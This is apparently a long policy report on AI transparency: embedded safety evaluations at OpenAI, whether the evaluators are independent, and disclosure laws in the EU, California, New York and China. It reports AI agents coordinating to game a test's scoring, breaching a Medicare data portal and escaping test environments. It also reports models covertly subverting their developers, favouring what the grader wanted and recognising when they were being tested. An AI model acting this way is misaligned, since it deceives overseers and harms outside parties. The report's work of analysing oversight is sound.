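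The letter gives the Forum's existing standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to codify such conditions. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in about 19 pages, including a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes its main provisions on independence:

- **Control.** The company under evaluation did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
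- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator clearly disclosed any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- **Shares.** The evaluator's disclosures include any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment.** The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors.

These provisions mostly require disclosure. For example, if a competitor owns shares in an evaluator, the evaluator can meet the standard by disclosing the shareholding, and readers then have to decide how much it matters. The Forum names METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and Transluce's evaluation of how models handle mental health among the early uses of AEF-1.

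### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus researchers who can explain them |
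| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and documents on OpenAI's case for safety |
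| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal about faults in a training run? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to try. It has also agreed in outline to conduct a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

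The pilots last much longer than a typical pre-release test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, whereas the tests of GPT-6 Astra took three days. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes it possible to compare them with the Forum's conditions:

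| | Forum's condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff have for comparable work | A selection, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None at all, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Control of the report | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Editorial control for Transluce, subject to the two limits below |
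| Redaction | Temporary, and only to protect a short list of interests | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Internal-only models | Public release of findings, with no separate exception | At least one such model to study, but no published results about it |
| Appeal | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | First a contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

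If the usual steps are not enough, Transluce can take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

The redaction clause is the biggest departure from the letter. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is "non-public information", since evaluators are embedded to get access to it. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its work.

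Apollo plans two reports. Its redaction terms are a little better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter for conversations with staff, because Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

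In its pilot, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but it is hard to count as a check on the company.

### How far this is from employee access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive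 conversation.

Von Arx wants interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. This is persuasive, because a newcomer with six weeks and thousands of transcripts has little idea where to start. Staff who know of a problem will be less likely to mention it if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting company statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's agreement supports the idea of a gradual start, since both sides intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though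 they have not settled the details.

The point about standards is weaker because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. Although the industry had not adopted them, OpenAI could have used them as a starting point. Starting small is sensible when a company is letting outsiders handle unreleased models and training data, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but says the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge, because it presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

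### Apollo's complaint in December

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

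Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

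Apollo was going to assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

One part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that model. It would not show how staff use models day to day, so it could not be used to assess the third claim. Chen's word "initial" allows for wider access later. But in its announcement, OpenAI had promised access to more than one model ("selected public and unreleased models"), as well as monitoring systems, in the first stage alone. Unless the agreement itself says otherwise, Apollo seems to be right about what OpenAI announced. The talks were continuing as of December 5.

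### What other companies have done

On November 5, before OpenAI's pilots began, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had pledged first. Apollo's most recent published work at Google is a pre-release evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon, which is the older kind of outside testing. Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested significantly more often, a familiar problem in such testing that reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When asked whether it was in a test, the model greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning.

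### What deeper access has found so far

The OpenAI pilots have yet to produce reports, so the evidence on what deeper access can achieve comes from earlier work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 included an evaluation of OpenAI. Apollo cites the report for its point about company procedures, which an outsider with only an API account cannot check.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have seen that it was under attack, but working out how many agents took part and what they appeared to want almost certainly required records from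 inside OpenAI.

METR's success in August is the best argument so far for letting evaluators work inside AI companies, but METR was investigating a known incident. It knew which test had gone wrong and roughly when. An embedded evaluator looking for unnoticed problems has much more to search, so METR's success does not show that the pilots will find the next problem before it causes harm.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic had the most effect on public debate. It described how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development, which made people ask how close leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more powerful ones. NPR reports that some people in the field then called for new regulation. No test of a released Claude model could have measured how quickly the company's research was moving.

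Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also supports its argument for studying models during training. The two organisations found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what they believed their grader wanted over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A researcher with only the final checkpoint might have found this preference but could not have seen it grow. In another joint study, a training method substantially reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it, and the models' ability to recognise tests again made the results harder to interpret.

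### Whether the evaluators are independent

When evaluators get deeper access, the public has to rely on them more, because few other people can see the same material. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does too little to guarantee evaluators' independence. Medical journals' conflict-of-interest policies are about a page long, yet they routinely close gaps that the much longer AEF-1 leaves open.

The clearest gap is in the employment question, which covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out those who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or are waiting for an offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous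 employment. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the researcher's previous job.

AEF-1 has a broader clause under which evaluators should disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, which plainly includes a job negotiation. In the Anthropic case, readers did receive this information, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. But the case of the former OpenAI employee suggests that evaluators cannot be relied on to volunteer information that the checklist does not cover. Adding a question about the past four years would be easy, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

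Goodfire has ties to two competing companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the assessment because of it. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant and bar panel members with such ties from voting on the recommendations they affect. The investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does.

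A stricter rule would have a drawback, because few people know how to investigate a frontier training run, and many of them learned by working at one of the companies. Barring all of them for four years might leave evaluators who are independent but miss things. This is a reason to let former employees take part after disclosing the connection, or to keep them out of the final judgement, but it does not justify leaving the connection off the form. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the companies do not seem to consider such rules unworkable.

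The hardest problem is that evaluators rely on companies for future access, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to be gentle even if the company doesn't pay them. Transluce, for example, will write its first report while it waits for OpenAI to settle the terms of a larger assessment. This pressure does not always work, since Apollo criticised OpenAI in the middle of a pilot. Whether OpenAI invites Apollo back will be better evidence of how strong the pressure is.

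### From inside access to public evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell the public much. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators largely because of what happens before a model is released, but Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing anything about internal-only models. If its staff found such a model preparing something like the July attack, they could report it to the Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

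Some confidentiality is justified, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them. The committee also has more power over OpenAI than the public does. But it is part of the OpenAI Foundation, and outsiders who doubt the company's account have no obvious reason to be reassured by the foundation's silence. A time limit like the one in the Forum's letter would protect the company while it fixed a problem and still let the public learn of it eventually.

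If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Having several evaluators would help if they examined the same question separately, but the four pilots mostly study different questions. Apollo and Transluce have the right to describe the limits they worked under. Without that right, the dispute over Apollo's access might have stayed private until the reports came out, or permanently.

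How much the public should expect from embedding also matters for regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. The evaluators themselves claim less. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and the Forum's signatories want them alongside broader access for independent researchers.

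The pilots also cover only some of the questions that people outside the companies have. They examine whether models deceive their developers and whether the developers would notice. None is designed to test whether a deployed system treats Black and white loan applicants differently or gives worse medical answers in some languages than in others.

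## What the law requires companies to disclose

OpenAI's embedded evaluators see only what OpenAI agrees to show them, but legal duties to disclose apply whether or not a company agrees. A few of these duties cover questions that the pilots leave out, such as why a lender refused someone a loan. A duty's effect depends heavily on who receives the information. The loan applicant gets no help from a confidential report to a regulator, who in turn learns little from an explanation sent to one applicant.

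The table groups some of the main duties by recipient. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, and its AB 2013 covers training data. New York State's RAISE Act also covers frontier models, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring algorithms.

| Recipient | Law | What the company must disclose | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
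| Person affected | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | 1970s | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages for one person |
| Person affected | AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | August 2, 2026 on paper, probably December 2, 2027 in practice | Left to member states |
| Users and audiences | AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with AI, or that content is synthetic | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for marks on older systems' output) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
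| Downstream businesses | AI Act, Article 53 | A general-purpose model's capabilities and limits | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Regulator | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Regulator | SB 53 | Critical incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
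| Regulator and public | RAISE Act | Critical incidents to the regulator, safety documents to the public | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | China's algorithm rules | Details of an algorithm, with a self-assessment | March 1, 2022 | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| Public | AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training data | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Public | SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
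| Public | AB 2013 | Description of training data | January 1, 2026 | None specified |
| Job applicants and public | Local Law 144 | Use of a hiring algorithm, and yearly bias audit results | July 2023 | $1,500 per violation |

### The EU timetable after the July amendments

An AI system counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is on a list that includes credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system will have to keep technical documentation and tell deployers how accurate the system is and where it fails. These requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the regulated products, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies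 were not ready.

A system already on the market by the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so some systems may never have to comply. The exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. A company could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without documenting it under the Act. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

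The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models or most of the duties to inform users. As of early December 2026, these disclosure duties are therefore in force:

- Developers of general-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 must document them. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the EU could not enforce this until August 2, 2026. Developers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027.
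- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers must label deepfakes.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put machine-readable marks on the output. For systems launched before August 2026, this duty began on December 2.

### Explanations for the person affected

Of the AI Act's provisions, Article 86 comes closest to what a refused applicant wants. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A lender would have to explain how it used the model's score and what mainly led to the refusal, but would not have to disclose the model's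 refusal rates for other groups.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone Article 86. But it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. That argument seems fairly strong. In the meantime, people in the EU can use the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions.

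American borrowers have had a narrower but firmer right for about fifty years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal of credit, such as missed payments, even if a model made the decision. A lender might choose these reasons by taking the features with the largest Shapley values, but that would not tell the applicant which change would have been enough to get the loan.

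### Duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give different information to the regulator, other businesses and the public. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand the most, including technical documentation that covers a model's architecture and size, how the developer trained and tested it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy training used. This includes much of what the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies disclosed least, but the office keeps it confidential.

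Businesses that want to build a product on the model receive a shorter set of facts, enough to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties.

Developers must publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A large developer lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. If it scraped two million domains, it would list 200,000. The owner of a small website among the other 1.8 million could not tell from the summary whether the developer had scraped their site.

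Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

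A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. Companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the preamble to the July amendments, codes of practice do not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

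### How the EU has begun to enforce them

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. A company can be punished just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained these powers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler represents providers of general-purpose models and had found the office very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers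 and for businesses that use the models.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's evaluators are studying some of the same topics, but a company cannot lawfully refuse to answer the Commission.

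The law may not cover the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that its agents were only taking an internal test, and the Commission could reply that the test became a real-world one when it reached another company's computers. If the company is right, the Act excludes much of the period before release that Apollo considers most dangerous.

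### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so the most important duties on AI developers come from states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on its use.

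Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to do more:

1. They publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage risks from using models internally. They then have to follow it.
2. They add to each model report a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
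3. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law would not cover a lending model that discriminated against a million people.

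SB 53's rules on redaction are stricter than those in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. A company can withhold only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

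AB 2013, in force since the same day, covers many more companies because it applies to developers of any size. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022 and available to Californians. The developer must post a high-level description of its training data, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI has challenged it in court, partly on trade-secret grounds.

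New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which the law firm Davis Polk dates to March 27, 2026, adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Unlike California, New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the department could expand companies' duties without a new law.

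In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, as the National Law Review notes. It directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. The state laws therefore stand for now, but a federal statute could displace them.

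### China's filing system

In China, companies disclose first to the regulator. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's assessment of its safety. Later rules extended this requirement to public generative AI services.

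The regulator publishes only a short entry for each algorithm. Companies must also tell users that they use an algorithm, describe its basic principles, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. A Chinese user therefore has some rights that an American user lacks. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", so the filings help the government control what people see. Disclosure to a regulator makes a company more accountable to the government, but not necessarily to the public.

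### Reporting incidents

Documentation describes how a developer expects its model to behave. Incident reports cover what went wrong, but the rules differ on what counts as an incident and how fast a company has to act.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services |
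| Usual deadline | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Position in December 2026 | In force for signatories | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 also requires a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" covers stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that can count without actual harm, and only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

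OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 included cases that these rules would probably miss. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

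If the effects were minor, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way described above. Even then, Australia might not have been told, because the report would have gone to California's emergency office. That office may pass it to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. Shorter deadlines would not solve this problem. Australia needed a requirement that developers tell an organisation when their agent has entered its system, and none of these three sets of rules seems to contain one.

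Californians would also have learned less from mandatory reports than from OpenAI's voluntary ones. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law because publishing the details could endanger the public or hamper the response. From January 2027, the emergency office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. OpenAI's voluntary reports name the company and describe what happened, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when.

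California has also used its ordinary legal powers. In September its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state can subpoena records that no disclosure law covers, but only after it learns that something happened.

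### Whether companies comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for race and sex bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search employers' websites and job listings for these disclosures, as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) a notice.

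The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these explains it.

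The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits looked good. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment cases, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. Perhaps the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not cover it, and publish nothing.

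The city did little to check whether employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three-quarters never reached the right department. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

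There seems to be no comparable count for the AI Act or SB 53. The closest is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence of the code's effect, because the team finished scoring within months of the code's publication, before the EU could enforce anything, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

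SB 53 gives outsiders a published framework to compare with a company's conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and disputed the group's reading of the framework. Companies write their own frameworks and can make compliance easier by keeping them vague, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

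Most of what regulators receive under either law comes from the companies themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to develop the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

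### The burden on smaller firms

Critics object that disclosure laws impose too much paperwork on companies, especially small ones. Howell (2024), in *Transparency—Like Charity—Begins at Home?*, counted some 467 action areas in a draft US guideline on generative AI, and considered the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems even more onerous. A start-up without a large company's compliance department might have to take engineers off its product to do this work.

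Legislators have responded mainly by setting thresholds. According to the California committee, SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. A company just above that threshold faces a maximum penalty of 0.2% of its revenue for a violation, so the objection is weak for SB 53. Large developers can also include the required model information in the system cards that most of them already publish.

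The objection is stronger against laws that apply to companies of every size, such as AB 2013 and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. For high-risk systems, the July amendments direct the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. The amendments also lower the maximum fines for small mid-caps. Previously, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could have been fined up to €15 million for most violations. The limit is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which for this company is €3 million.

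Thresholds leave gaps, because a small company can do a lot of harm. A lender with 50 employees can refuse thousands of people with one biased model. A simpler form suits such a lender better than an exemption, provided that it still requires error rates by group. SB 53 has a different gap, because it does not cover a developer that builds a highly capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, however large the developer's revenue. The state's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

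Howell also argues that governments that demand transparency should practise it. Howell's example is an audit of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. The auditors reported that participating governments had pressured them not to publish embarrassing findings. New York City's experience supports this argument, since the public learned how little the city was checking only through the state comptroller's audit.

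## Trade secrets, security and other reasons for withholding information

Laws that require AI companies to disclose information also let them withhold some of it. California's SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security, and the EU's AI Office keeps the documentation it receives confidential. Where no law requires disclosure, companies give the same two reasons, and also cite the risk of copyright suits and of copying by rivals, their users' privacy, and competition law. Some also see no reward for openness. Each reason justifies withholding some kinds of information much better than others.

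### What makes something a trade secret

US and EU law define a trade secret in slightly different words, but both set three conditions:

1. People in the field do not generally know the information and could not easily find it out.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. Its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

No office registers trade secrets, so a company decides for itself what to call one, and a court examines the claim only if somebody brings a case. Protection can last indefinitely, but it does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, and it ends once the information is public. Companies' best argument for caution is therefore that a regulator who publishes a secret by mistake cannot undo the damage.

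The weights of Earnest's lending models would probably have qualified as trade secrets, since a rival could have used them without paying for the research. The case for withholding refusal rates by race is weaker, because a competitor could do little with them, though secrecy might spare a lender a lawsuit. The case for withholding the reasons for an individual refusal is weaker still, because American lenders have had to give them for about fifty years and the industry has continued to operate.

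Courts and regulators can often require disclosure of even a genuine trade secret and keep it confidential, though they have differed on when they should.

### Loomis and the secret risk score

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. The report rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and refused to disclose its "trade secret" algorithm. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process, because nobody can challenge a score's validity without knowing how the software calculates it.

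In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled unanimously against Loomis. One reason, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, was that the sentencing judge had relied on independent factors as well as the risk score. The court added that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate the score. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weighting.

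Loomis could have confirmed every answer and still received a wrong score, because checking the inputs would not reveal a fault in how they were weighted. A judge who is warned to be careful still doesn't know whether the score is too high or by how much. The secret may also have had little value. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65% on Florida data.

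The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (*Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so the ruling stands, but it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

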